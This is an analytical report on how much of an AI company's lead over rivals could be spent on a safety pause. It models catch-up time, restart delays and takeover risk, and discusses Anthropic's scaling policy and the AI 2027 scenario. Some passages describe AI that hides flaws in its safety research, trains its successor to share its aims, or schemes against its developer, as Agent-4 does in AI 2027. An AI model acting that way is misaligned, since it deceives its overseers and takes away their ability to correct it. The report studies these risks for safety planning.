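Anthropic reportedly held back Mythos for about four months before releasing it. Suppose a rival released an equally capable model six months after that. If the rival had finished its model a month before releasing it, it would have been about nine months behind Anthropic in development. If it had kept the finished model secret for five months, it would have been only about five months behind, even though the gap between the releases would still be six months.

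A rival that uses its best model for research and sells an older one is dangerous to a leader that pauses, because it can catch up without any visible change in the measured lag. The leader knows when it finished its own models, but it sees a rival's progress only when the rival releases something or lets outsiders test it. Holding back its best model costs the rival sales, so a company short of money is less likely to keep doing it than one with rich owners or government backing.

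## How much of the catch-up time can be used for safety

AI Futures Project argues that if China were about to overtake a paused United States, the United States could speed up again. This works only if Americans notice in time, decide quickly, and have a better model ready before Chinese developers catch up. The time a leader can plan to spend on safety is therefore shorter than the catch-up time.

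### What to subtract

A leader that wants to stay ahead needs a better model by the time its rival catches up, and training one can take about three months. Keeping data, code and chips ready during the pause would shorten that time.

A chief executive may need days to decide to restart training, but a government that ordered the pause may need months. Safety researchers can keep working in the meantime, but results that arrive after the decision come too late to affect it, and may come too late to change how the leader trains its next model.

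The leader also learns about its rival's progress late, often only when the rival releases a model. The rival could therefore speed up, and the leader might not find out for months. The leader could ignore this delay only if it knew the rival's speed exactly, because it could then set a restart date in advance. Gan gives a condition for staying ahead when a rival secretly breaks an agreement to pause. The time to detect the breach plus the time to restart must be shorter than the catch-up time, unless the pause is due to end sooner anyway.

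Finally, the estimate of the rival's speed may be wrong from the start, so the leader needs to keep some time in reserve. The example below starts with AI Futures Project's estimate that China would take a year to catch up. The amounts subtracted from that year are all invented.

| | Months |
|---|---|
| Estimated catch-up time | 12.0 |
| Reserve in case the rival is 25% faster than expected | −2.4 |
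| Noticing the rival's progress | −2.0 |
| Deciding to restart | −1.0 |
| Training a better model | −3.0 |
| **Usable safety time** | **3.6** |

Less than a third of the year is left for safety work. The delays take six months however long the catch-up time is, so small changes in the catch-up estimate have a large effect on the usable time. The usable time would be zero with a catch-up time of 7.5 months, 1.2 months with nine months, and 13.2 months with two years. Shortening the restart by a month adds a full month of usable time, while an extra month of catch-up time adds only 0.8 months.

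A company that pauses alone has much less time to spare. If its closest rival needs three months to catch up, a three-month training run uses all of that time. The company has to prepare a much faster restart before it pauses, or accept that it may lose the lead for a while.

The leader may also want to save part of its lead for later. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan that accompanies AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040. The plan is for a responsible company whose rivals would overtake it within one to 12 months. The company pauses, makes its AI systems trustworthy enough to run further AI development, and hands the work over to them. It uses most of its lead for the pause but keeps some so that the AI systems also have time to proceed safely. A leader that resumes with no lead has to go as fast as its rival from the first day, even if it finds new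 problems. In the example, holding back two months would leave only 1.6 months for the pause.

### Which level should the clock run to?

A leader that only wants to stay ahead should measure the time until a rival reaches the level at which the leader paused. To estimate how long the world has before someone else builds a dangerous system, it should instead measure the time until a rival reaches the level at which systems become dangerous.

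The dangerous level of capability may be below the level at which the leader stopped. Suppose the leader passed the dangerous level two months before the pause, and a rival is following the same path six months behind. The rival reaches that level four months into the pause, two months before it catches up with the leader.

The difference is larger for a rival that copies much of its progress, because it covers the early part of the gap fastest. Gan's main follower needs 12 months to catch up but less than five to cover the first half of the gap. If systems become dangerous at the halfway point, the rival has dangerous systems for more than seven months of a 12-month pause. Those systems are no safer because the leader is still ahead. The pause can reduce the danger from them only if it produces safety methods that the rival adopts, or defences against what the rival's systems might do.

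If the leader stops below the dangerous level, rivals will take longer to reach that level than to catch up with the leader. Suppose the leader stops at month 12 of Gan's takeoff period and would have reached the dangerous level at month 15. A rival following the same path six months behind catches up after six months but reaches the dangerous level only after nine.

A rival that depends on copying may take much longer to advance past the leader's level, because it has nothing left to copy. If the leader halts at the start of the takeoff period, Gan's main follower catches up after a year and then needs another 16.5 months to advance by 0.1 index points (calculated here). The leader would have made the same advance in six months at full speed.

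Different dangers begin at different levels of capability. OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, so a leader that stopped now might already be above the dangerous level for hacking. It would probably still be below the level at which AI can build its own successor without people. The leader could therefore have little time left for safety work on hacking, but a good deal for work on AI that builds its own successor.

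### Does it matter if the rival gets ahead for a while?

In Gan's main example, a leader can halt for 36 months at the start of the takeoff period and still complete that period first, at month 39.6, even though its rival overtakes it after 12 months.

The leader wins because it never stopped installing chips. By month 36 its research capacity is eight times what it was at the start, so it gets through the takeoff period in 3.6 months instead of 18. Once the rival is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at 0.131 times the leader's speed at the same date and level of capability. By the same equations, the rival leads for almost 26 months but never by more than 0.21 index points.

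If only finishing first mattered, the leader could wait much longer than some rivals need to catch up. The table shows how much longer for three followers, each six months behind when the leader halts at the start of the takeoff period. The last column is calculated here from Gan's equations.

| Follower's research capacity, compared with the leader's | Catch-up time | Longest wait that still lets the leader finish first |
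|---|---|---|
| 0.131, with copying | 12.0 months | 45.9 months |
| 0.71, own research only | 6.0 months | 13.4 months |
| Equal, own research only | 4.4 months | 4.4 months |

The two times are the same against an equal rival, because a leader that falls behind such a rival has no advantage that would let it catch up. The 45.9 months in the first row are therefore little reassurance to an American company pausing alone.

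The longer waits also assume that the rival gains nothing from being ahead except better tools for its own research. In 26 months it could win over the leader's customers, buy more chips with the revenue, or use its better AI to break into the leader's systems. Gan accepts that a temporary lead may be valuable in itself and treats the loss of the lead as decisive when analysing agreements between countries. Catching up so fast is also a safety problem, because even with three years of extra safety research, the leader would have only 3.6 months to deal with whatever went wrong during the most dangerous stretch.

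A leader might let the rival pass for good. The roadmap in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* calls this "self immolation". The company stops improving its models, puts everything into safety research, and offers the results to whoever takes the lead. This would also show governments that the company took the danger seriously. The main objections in the roadmap are that competitors might fail to apply the results properly and that chief executives would almost certainly refuse. A company willing to do this could continue its safety work after rivals catch up, although the danger from those rivals would still limit that work.

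### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader can also keep advancing at a lower speed. Suppose it moves at a constant speed v. The rival's own research adds a points a month, and copying closes a share δ of the gap G each month, as before. The gap then changes at the leader's speed minus the rival's:

dG/dt = v − a − δG

Because copying fades as the gap shrinks, the gap settles where the two speeds are equal:

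**settled gap = (v − a) / δ**

In Gan's Proposition 2, the rival never overtakes the leader if v is at least as large as a, because copying cannot take the rival past the developer it copies. If v is smaller than a, the rival's own research eventually takes it past the leader, unless the leader reaches the end first.

A leader that stays ahead in this way still loses time. The smaller gap means that the rival would need less time to catch up if the leader later had to stop completely. Putting the settled gap into the formula for catch-up time gives:

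**time left for a full stop = ln(v/a) / δ**

The next table assumes a rival that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader halted. If research speeds are constant, such a rival gets about 80% of its progress by copying, so its own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's full speed. The times in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Leader's speed, compared with full speed | Time left for a full stop after 12 months | Time left in the long run |
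|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 50% | 8.2 months | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 5.1 months | 1.6 months |
| 20% (the rival's own research speed) | 4.4 months | Approaches zero |
| 10% | 2.5 months | Rival overtakes after 16 months |
| 0% | None | Rival overtakes after 12 months |

A leader working at a quarter of full speed stays ahead indefinitely but ends up with less than two months to respond to an emergency, which is less time than a training run takes.

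A leader can sometimes preserve more of its margin by pausing and then resuming full speed than by slowing steadily. If it stopped for six months and then ran at full speed for six, it would make the same progress in the year as if it ran at half speed throughout, but it would end with a margin of 9.9 months instead of 8.2, because the gap widens again when it speeds up. However, its margin would fall to six months halfway through the year, and it would have to make all its progress in half the time.

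Gan finds that when research accelerates, the leader can keep its lead with very little capability research. If the leader puts about 0.86% of its computing power into capability research, its main follower never overtakes. At 0.5%, with a quarter of the computing power going to safety, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. AI Futures Project suggests using 70% for customers and 25% for safety, which leaves 5% for capabilities. Gan calculates that a leader with this split stays ahead throughout, but its catch-up time falls as low as 4.5 months, compared with 9.9 in a full-speed race. Given the six months of delays in the earlier example, the leader could not stop completely at that point and expect to keep its lead.

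The roadmap describes a case in which slowing down has almost no downside. If American security is poor, and Chinese progress comes mostly from stolen models and methods, American companies could go only as fast as China would go by default, a strategy the roadmap calls "China match". This makes sense under that assumption, because a rival that depends on theft slows down when its victim does. It would be a mistake if China's own research turned out to be faster than expected, since the American companies would already have used up the margin they needed to respond.

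### The same gap, less time

In a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the time to respond to cheating shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example above, that time falls by about half in two years.

Followers that do all their own research gain the most from extra chips, so the time against them shrinks faster:

| Follower's research capacity, compared with the leader's | Cheats at the start | Cheats after 12 months | Cheats after 24 months |
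|---|---|---|---|
| 0.131, with copying | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.71, own research only | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Equal, own research only | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |

Suppose inspectors need ten months to discover a secret project. They would find one that starts on the first day of the pause in time, because it needs 12 months to overtake the leader. But a project that starts a year later would overtake the leader more than a month before they found it. Inspectors who looked only at the capability gap would see no reason to change their methods.

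The delays from the earlier example have a similar effect. Noticing, deciding and retraining take six months. The time left over is six months at the start of the agreement, falls to 2.6 months after a year, and reaches zero by the end of the second year.

Gan also calculates how long both countries would consider an agreement worth the cost of monitoring it, using invented values for what each stands to gain. The result is 18.9 months if the leader can restart at once, 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and 10.9 if it takes two. The exact figures mean little, but they show that a slow restart can shorten an agreement by much more than the delay. A leader preparing for a mutual pause therefore has good reason to practise restarting, even though this may look like preparing to cheat.

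AI Futures Project hopes that international agreements could provide years and perhaps decades, compared with a year or so from an American slowdown alone. It recognises that unused chips would pile up and could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. AI 2040 therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". A milder remedy is to stop installing chips. In Gan's model this would keep the response time from shrinking, because a project that started late would have no more computing power than one that started early. The other options are to speed up detection as the agreement ages or to end the agreement earlier.

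### What the time might buy

In an illustrative estimate, AI Futures Project puts the chance that AI takes over irreversibly at 75% if takeoff happens at full speed. If the government limited how much risk each company could run, the chance would fall to about 40%, with the United States still ahead of China. The group says it is highly uncertain about how hard alignment is. The 40% figure also assumes that companies slow down when assessors find the danger too high, so a plain pause of the same length might reduce the risk less.

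Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts scenarios by how much time people are willing to secure for safety. Plan A has strong international cooperation and about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C is closest to a company's pause. The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the work, perhaps in a "janky" way. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. A fifth scenario, Plan E, has almost no dedicated safety effort. Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

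Gan's model gives a rough idea of what shorter periods might be worth. It treats AI Futures Project's 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, and works out how useful safety research must be to produce it. A year of research has to cut the danger at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been. The same equation gives these results for shorter pauses, calculated here:

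| Safety work before the takeoff continues | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 2 months (the low end of Plan C) | 69% |
| 3.6 months (the usable time in the example) | 64% |
| 9 months (the high end of Plan C) | 48% |
| 12 months | 40% |

The figures depend entirely on AI Futures Project's guess, so they are not evidence that pausing works. They show how much of the promised benefit is lost if a year of catch-up time contains only a few months of usable time. They apply to a leader that puts no more of its computing power into safety than usual, and a leader that put in more could expect a better result.

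The benefit of a pause depends at least as much on how the leader uses the time as on how long the pause lasts. In Gan's simulations with a racing follower, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if nobody pauses. A 12-month pause by the leader lowers it to 29% if the computing power goes into safety research, but only to 71% if all of it goes to customers. Even the 29% figure holds only if the first country to finish its takeoff can make the other's AI safe or stop it. If both takeoffs run to the end, the chance is 94% with the pause and 99% without. A pause may therefore achieve little unless the leader also has a plan for its rivals.

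Some people who take such plans seriously think the safety work would take far longer than any likely lead. Suppose a rival is three months away from AI that rapidly improves itself, and that dealing with this safely requires 25 to 125 years of research at the usual pace. The work would then take 100 to 500 times as long as the lead. Even the ten years of Plan A would be too short without a great deal of help from AI. If people had to check all of that help, research might go only ten times as fast, so three months would yield two and a half years' worth of research. The estimate of 25 to 125 years is also a guess, but it would have to be too high by a factor of ten or more for a short pause to be enough by itself.

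The roadmap is hardly more hopeful. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* quotes it as saying that the most likely outcome of its plan is arguably an AI takeover, because the company has so little time. The roadmap recommends using AI during the pause to gain more time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or by demonstrating the dangers to governments. A few months of work that led to an agreement lasting years could be worth much more than the same months spent on alignment alone.

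Racing to gain a lead can also defeat its purpose. Carlsmith worries that it could leave nobody far in front, and it also uses up time that developers could have devoted to safety along the way. A company can justify racing as a way to gain time for safety only if it expects to gain more usable time at the end than it gave up earlier, and a three-month lead is unlikely to provide that.

### What Anthropic has promised to do with a lead

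In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, Anthropic promises to use a lead for safety. Under the version that took effect in February, if Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. This commitment lasts only while Anthropic believes it has "a significant lead".

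The policy doesn't define "significant", but the first condition shows that the lead is a kind of catch-up time. The condition depends on a forecast of how soon a competitor will have a highly capable model, so it measures the time to a fixed level of capability rather than to Anthropic's own level. Highly capable models are those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic revised the threshold in July and said it was meant to capture the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

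Because the threshold is fixed, the size of the capability gap doesn't determine whether the condition holds. If a rival were a month from reaching the threshold, the condition would not hold, even if Anthropic's best model were far above it and the gap were enormous. If the rival were just below the threshold but had too few chips to cross it for a year, the condition could hold even with a small gap.

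The phrase "significant lead" is looser, and someone at Anthropic could read it as a calendar lag. That would be a bad guide to when to restart, because a rival can be about to catch up even when the lag is long. Reading it as the remaining catch-up time would fit the first condition better. Anthropic would then need to say how many months it needs to notice, decide and restart, since a lead shorter than that leaves no time for safety work.

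The promise may rarely apply. Rivals have typically taken about three months to match the leading model, and companies often keep their newest models secret, so clear evidence that no competitor is close will be hard to find. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether the condition holds, and this uncertainty releases it from the promise. A more cautious rule would let Anthropic move on only if there were evidence that a rival was close.

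Anthropic's reason for the condition is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe if the developers with the weakest protections then set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, concedes that earlier versions easily gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing alone. According to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, another reason was that the old rules gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to pause. The new wording may create a similar incentive, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant and can keep developing if it decides that the lead is too small.

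In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause without a significant lead. The July version of the policy says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that its commitments don't cover, but Anthropic has not promised to do so.

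## Pausing early or pausing late

A wide capability gap affects the value of a pause, even though it doesn't by itself make the pause longer. Suppose two leaders each have six months before a rival catches up. One pauses when its AI has just automated coding, and the other pauses a year later with much stronger systems. The second leader gains no extra months by waiting, because its rival gets better research tools as it advances. But the second leader has more capable AI to help with safety research, and the systems it studies are closer to the ones it fears. Those systems can also do more harm while it studies them.

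### What stronger AI adds to a pause

The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown. It objects to holding capability research at a constant share of computing power, because most of the extra time then comes at relatively low levels of capability. It wants that extra time later in the takeoff period, when moving too fast is more dangerous and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance.

Suppose a leader pauses for six months and AI doubles the speed of its safety research. In that time it does as much research as people without AI would do in a year. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, it does five years' worth in the same six months. With the weaker AI, it would have to pause for 30 months to do as much.

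The advantage shrinks if AI can't speed up everything. Suppose a fifth of the work takes as long as before, because people have to check results or wait for experiments to finish. Six months then yield ten months' worth of research with the weaker AI and about 21 with the stronger, so the second leader does about twice as much as the first instead of five times as much.

Later research may also be more relevant. Methods that work on today's models may fail on systems that reason differently or deceive people more skilfully. A leader that pauses later, with stronger systems, can test its methods on models closer to the ones it plans to build next.

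### Why a leader might stop sooner

The tenfold figure matters only if people can rely on the research. A strong system with aims of its own could hide flaws in its safety work, or train the next model to share its aims. AI Futures Project likes the rule confining AI research to older models partly because it delays the point at which AI can do these things. A leader that pauses after that point may get five years' worth of safety research but not trust it enough to use it.

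Checking the work takes time even when the AI is honest. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional but detailed forecast, people need several days to check what the leading company's AI does in a day. The company uses an older model to help, but that model understands less of the work than the newer one does.

A leader that plans to stop late may also stop later than it planned. AI Futures Project worries that by the time people agree that AI has automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Capability also rises more during a delay once research has accelerated. In Gan's model of the takeoff period, a leader that means to stop at month 6 but reacts two months late moves from 0.10 to 0.15 on the capability index. If it means to stop at month 15, the same delay takes it from 0.49 to 0.75 (calculated here).

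Pausing early has practical advantages too. A company with poor security can improve its defenses before it has a more dangerous model to protect. Companies and officials also get practice at pausing, and a first pause makes a second easier to propose. A government that plans to slow down later may change its mind before then.

But an early slowdown may use up time before the dangerous period begins. AI Futures Project says intervening earlier mainly delays the automation of coding and adds less time to the takeoff that follows. Its members are confident that aggressive slowing is right from roughly the point when AI automates coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive slowing would already be useful today, but all support trying a moderate version now.

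### Counting the danger of waiting

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan combines the benefit and the danger of a paused month in one formula. The danger comes from keeping an AI model in use, which is dangerous for as long as it runs, and from training a stronger one, which adds danger with every step up in capability. During a pause, the danger from training stops but the danger from use continues. Safety research reduces both from the time it is done.

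Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per month if none has happened yet. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The 75% risk of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff corresponds to an H of 1.39.

Let A be the hazard still ahead when the leader stops, m the monthly rate at which safety research reduces it, and w the hazard of running the present models for a month. For a short pause:

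**hazard saved per month of pause = mA − w**

The table shows the result calculated here from Gan's equations for a leader that moves the computing power it uses for capability research into safety. In that case, m is about 0.19.

| Month when the leader stops | Hazard still ahead (A) | Hazard of a month's waiting (w) | Hazard saved per month of pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 0.26 |
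| 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 0.21 |
| 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 0.14 |
| 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | −0.06 |

At month 0, waiting adds little danger because the leader's models are nearly harmless, and the research does a lot of good because almost all the danger is still ahead. By month 17, a month of waiting adds more danger than the research removes. Gan puts the turning point at month 16.7, or month 14.8 if the leader uses all its computing power to serve customers during the pause.

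These figures assume that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its results stay useful. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, the best time to start is still month 0. If half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then brings almost no benefit. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2, and the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%. By then the leader has covered only about 18% of the capability index (calculated here), so even this pause comes fairly early.

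Stronger AI might improve safety research by much more than a factor of three, but it can't undo the risk a leader has already taken. On Gan's figures, that risk is about 15% for the first 12 months at full speed. A leader that then paused and made all later AI perfectly safe would have the same total risk as one that paused for 12 months at the start (calculated here).

Gan finds another advantage of pausing early that doesn't depend on safety research. The leader's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so it later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. This advantage could disappear if taking each step faster makes the step itself more dangerous, a possibility that Gan's model excludes.

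Month 0 is when AI fully automates coding, which is about when AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin. Gan's calculations are therefore a reason for a company to stop near the beginning of the takeoff period, but they don't show that it should stop years earlier.

### Slowing late while a rival races

Two of AI Futures Project's proposals slow development mostly at high capability. One caps the risk a company may run each month, and the other confines AI research to older models. In Gan's simulations of the leader alone, they lower its risk of a catastrophe from 75% to 65% and 68%. But when a rival is racing, both raise the risk of a catastrophe somewhere in the world.

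| What the leader does | Catastrophe from either country | First catastrophe comes from the leader | First catastrophe comes from the rival | Leader's lowest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 67% | 13% | 9.9 months |
| Keeps to a monthly risk cap | 97% | 49% | 47% | 1.5 months |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 3.9 months |
| Puts 5% of computing power into capabilities and 25% into safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 4.5 months |
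| Pauses for 12 months at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 0 months |

(Rounding explains the small differences in the sums.)

A cap lets the leader move quickly while its models are weak and slows it most near the end, when they are strong enough to reach the limit. The rival keeps going and nearly catches up, so both countries have very capable systems at the same time. The rival's systems are also less safe, because Gan assumes it learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. The rule on older models has a similar effect.

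The figure in the leader's column falls from 67% to 49% partly because the column counts only first catastrophes, and under the cap the rival is more likely to cause one before the leader does. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the leader's own systems became that much safer.

The figures in the table, like the earlier ones for a 12-month pause, assume that the first country to finish its takeoff can end the danger from the other. Under this assumption, a leader that slows down near the end of its takeoff also delays the point at which it can end that danger. If both takeoffs instead run to the end, the risk is 99% under the cap and 97% under the rule on older models, compared with 99% when the leader races. The two rules then no longer increase the risk, but they barely reduce it.

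The simulated cap is cruder than the one AI Futures Project wants. In Gan's simulation, the rival races whatever the leader does, and the leader can respond to danger only by slowing down and moving computing power into safety. AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up. It also expects a cap to make companies withdraw models that misbehave and choose safer designs, even if those are less efficient. The simulation is a good reason not to impose a fixed cap without watching the rival, but it is weaker evidence about a cap that regulators adjust.

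The case for early action is strongest when nobody knows how well safety research works. Gan applied the rules to the leader alone and tested them under ten assumptions about how safety research works. A 12-month pause near the start, with safety research, lowered the risk by 21 to 68 percentage points. The cap's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise, and that of the rule on older models from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise. Slowing late did well when stronger AI or more computing power made safety research more productive, or when the danger continued after the takeoff period.

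In a slower takeoff, the best time to pause comes months later but at nearly the same level of capability. If the takeoff lasts 36 months and the rival races, the best time for the leader to pause alone is month 14.8, when it has covered only about 8% of the index (calculated here). The remaining risk is 49%, compared with 29% in the 18-month case.

### When safety demands the most work

The effort a developer has to make to stay safe is sometimes called the safety tax. The best time to pause depends partly on when this tax is highest. One view is that it peaks when AI is mildly to moderately better than people at most things.

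On this view the tax is fairly low for AI that is roughly as capable as people, because it has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to gain power of its own, or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because that takes so many chips. Developers can also watch for attempts to influence their research from within. Much stronger systems could do far more harm, but by the time they exist, researchers and their AI will have had a lot of practice and may have found designs that are easier to keep safe.

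The middle period is dangerous because AI may become superhuman at some kinds of research before others. Capability research is probably easier to automate than safety research, since developers can measure gains in a model's capability more easily than gains in its safety. Safety research may also need good judgement on questions that experiments can't settle. If capability research speeds up tenfold and safety research only twofold, developers must put a larger share of their effort into safety for it to keep up.

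A leader that accepts this view has reason to save some of its lead for the middle period. In Gan's model, that period comes near the end of the takeoff or after it, because the takeoff ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Gan's main figures exclude danger after the takeoff, so they may undervalue a late pause, whose results would still protect people then.

Some safety work can be done early, even though more will be needed later. A leader could use an early pause to automate safety research, so that it keeps pace with capability research afterwards. It could also use AI to help companies and governments coordinate before the most dangerous period begins.

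The expected fall in the tax is less certain than its rise. The fall depends partly on AI becoming good at questions without clear right answers, but recent models have improved most where answers are easy to check. If AI stays poor at questions without clear answers, the tax may remain high, and a leader that saved its whole lead for one dangerous moment would run out of time soon after that moment.

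### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes a fictional race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. Its two endings, a slowdown and a race, start from roughly the same position. Its numbers are detailed enough to test the formula that links lag and catch-up time.

In August 2027 China is two months behind. AI makes OpenBrain's research on better methods 25 times as fast, and DeepCent's ten times as fast. OpenBrain's speedup was also tenfold in June, which fits the two-month lag. If it rose steadily between June and August, OpenBrain made about as much progress on methods in that time as it would have made in 35 months without AI (this report's calculation), so the capability gap is nearly three years of research at that slower speed.

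China would need far less than three years to close the gap. DeepCent is moving at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half as many chips. If it also took twice as long as OpenBrain to cross the gap, it would catch up in four months. With Gan's square-root returns to computing power and growing stocks of chips, it would take about two and a half months. These are this report's own calculations. DeepCent's AI would keep improving as it caught up, so dividing 25 by ten and multiplying by the two-month lag, which gives five months, overstates the time needed.

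Losing access to OpenBrain's new ideas would probably not add much to DeepCent's catch-up times. By August, China has lost its last spy in the company and has to train its own models. The White House has a plan to give OpenBrain other American companies' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain could use the extra chips to do safety research or to restart faster, but they would not slow DeepCent down.

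The scenario also illustrates what OpenBrain would gain and lose by stopping at different times:

| Month in 2027 | OpenBrain's newest AI | Research speed, compared with no AI | How far the company can trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 | 3 times | Mostly aligned, but tends to flatter |
| June | Agent-3 | 10 times | Honest only about things that training can check |
| September | Agent-4 | 50 times | Schemes against the company |

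Measured only by speed, the AI is five times as useful for research in September as in June. But OpenBrain can't safely let Agent-4 do its safety research, and going back to Agent-3 would lose most of what it gained by waiting. Agent-3 isn't safe for everything either. In the story it tries to align Agent-4 and fails, partly because it can't tell success from failure well enough.

Real systems may not become less trustworthy as they improve. According to the scenario, misalignment would be much easier to notice in AI that still reasons in readable English. A leader that could read its AI's reasoning would have a better case for waiting than OpenBrain does.

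### Dividing a lead among several pauses

A leader could split its pause by stopping at the start of the takeoff period, resuming with part of its lead left, and stopping again later. The table compares three ways of spending 12 months, using results calculated here from Gan's equations for a leader without a rival. In the last column, stronger AI makes safety research during a pause at month 12 five times as productive, as in the comparison of twofold and tenfold AI.

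| How the leader spends 12 months | Risk if late research is no more productive | Risk if late research is five times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| All at month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Six months at month 0, six at month 12 | 19% | 7% |
| All at month 12 | 31% | 16% |

If stronger AI doesn't help, the leader should use its whole lead to pause at the start. If it helps a great deal, two pauses are much better than either single pause. The first protects the leader on the way to month 12, and the second uses the better tools. The second column also assumes that the leader can trust those tools, which it can't in *AI 2027*.

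Each extra pause adds restart delays, so a company with a three-month lead could lose most of it to stopping and starting twice. Splitting a lead between two pauses makes more sense for a country that is a year ahead.

The lead left for a second pause also depends on the rival. Suppose the rival is six months behind and does all its own research at the leader's speed. If the leader pauses for three months, its lead falls to three months and stays there, however long it then runs at full speed.

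A lead over a rival that copies can partly grow back. Take a rival that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up, with constant research speeds. After a six-month pause it needs only six more. If the leader then runs at full speed for a year, the catch-up time recovers to about 11 months, because the rival can't copy fast enough to stay close. The leader could pause for another six months and still have five left. (These figures are calculated here from Gan's constant-speed equations.)

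The lead takes a year to grow back after a pause, and the takeoff in Gan's main scenario lasts only 18 months. A leader that wants to recover its lead before a second pause should take the first one before the takeoff begins or very soon after.
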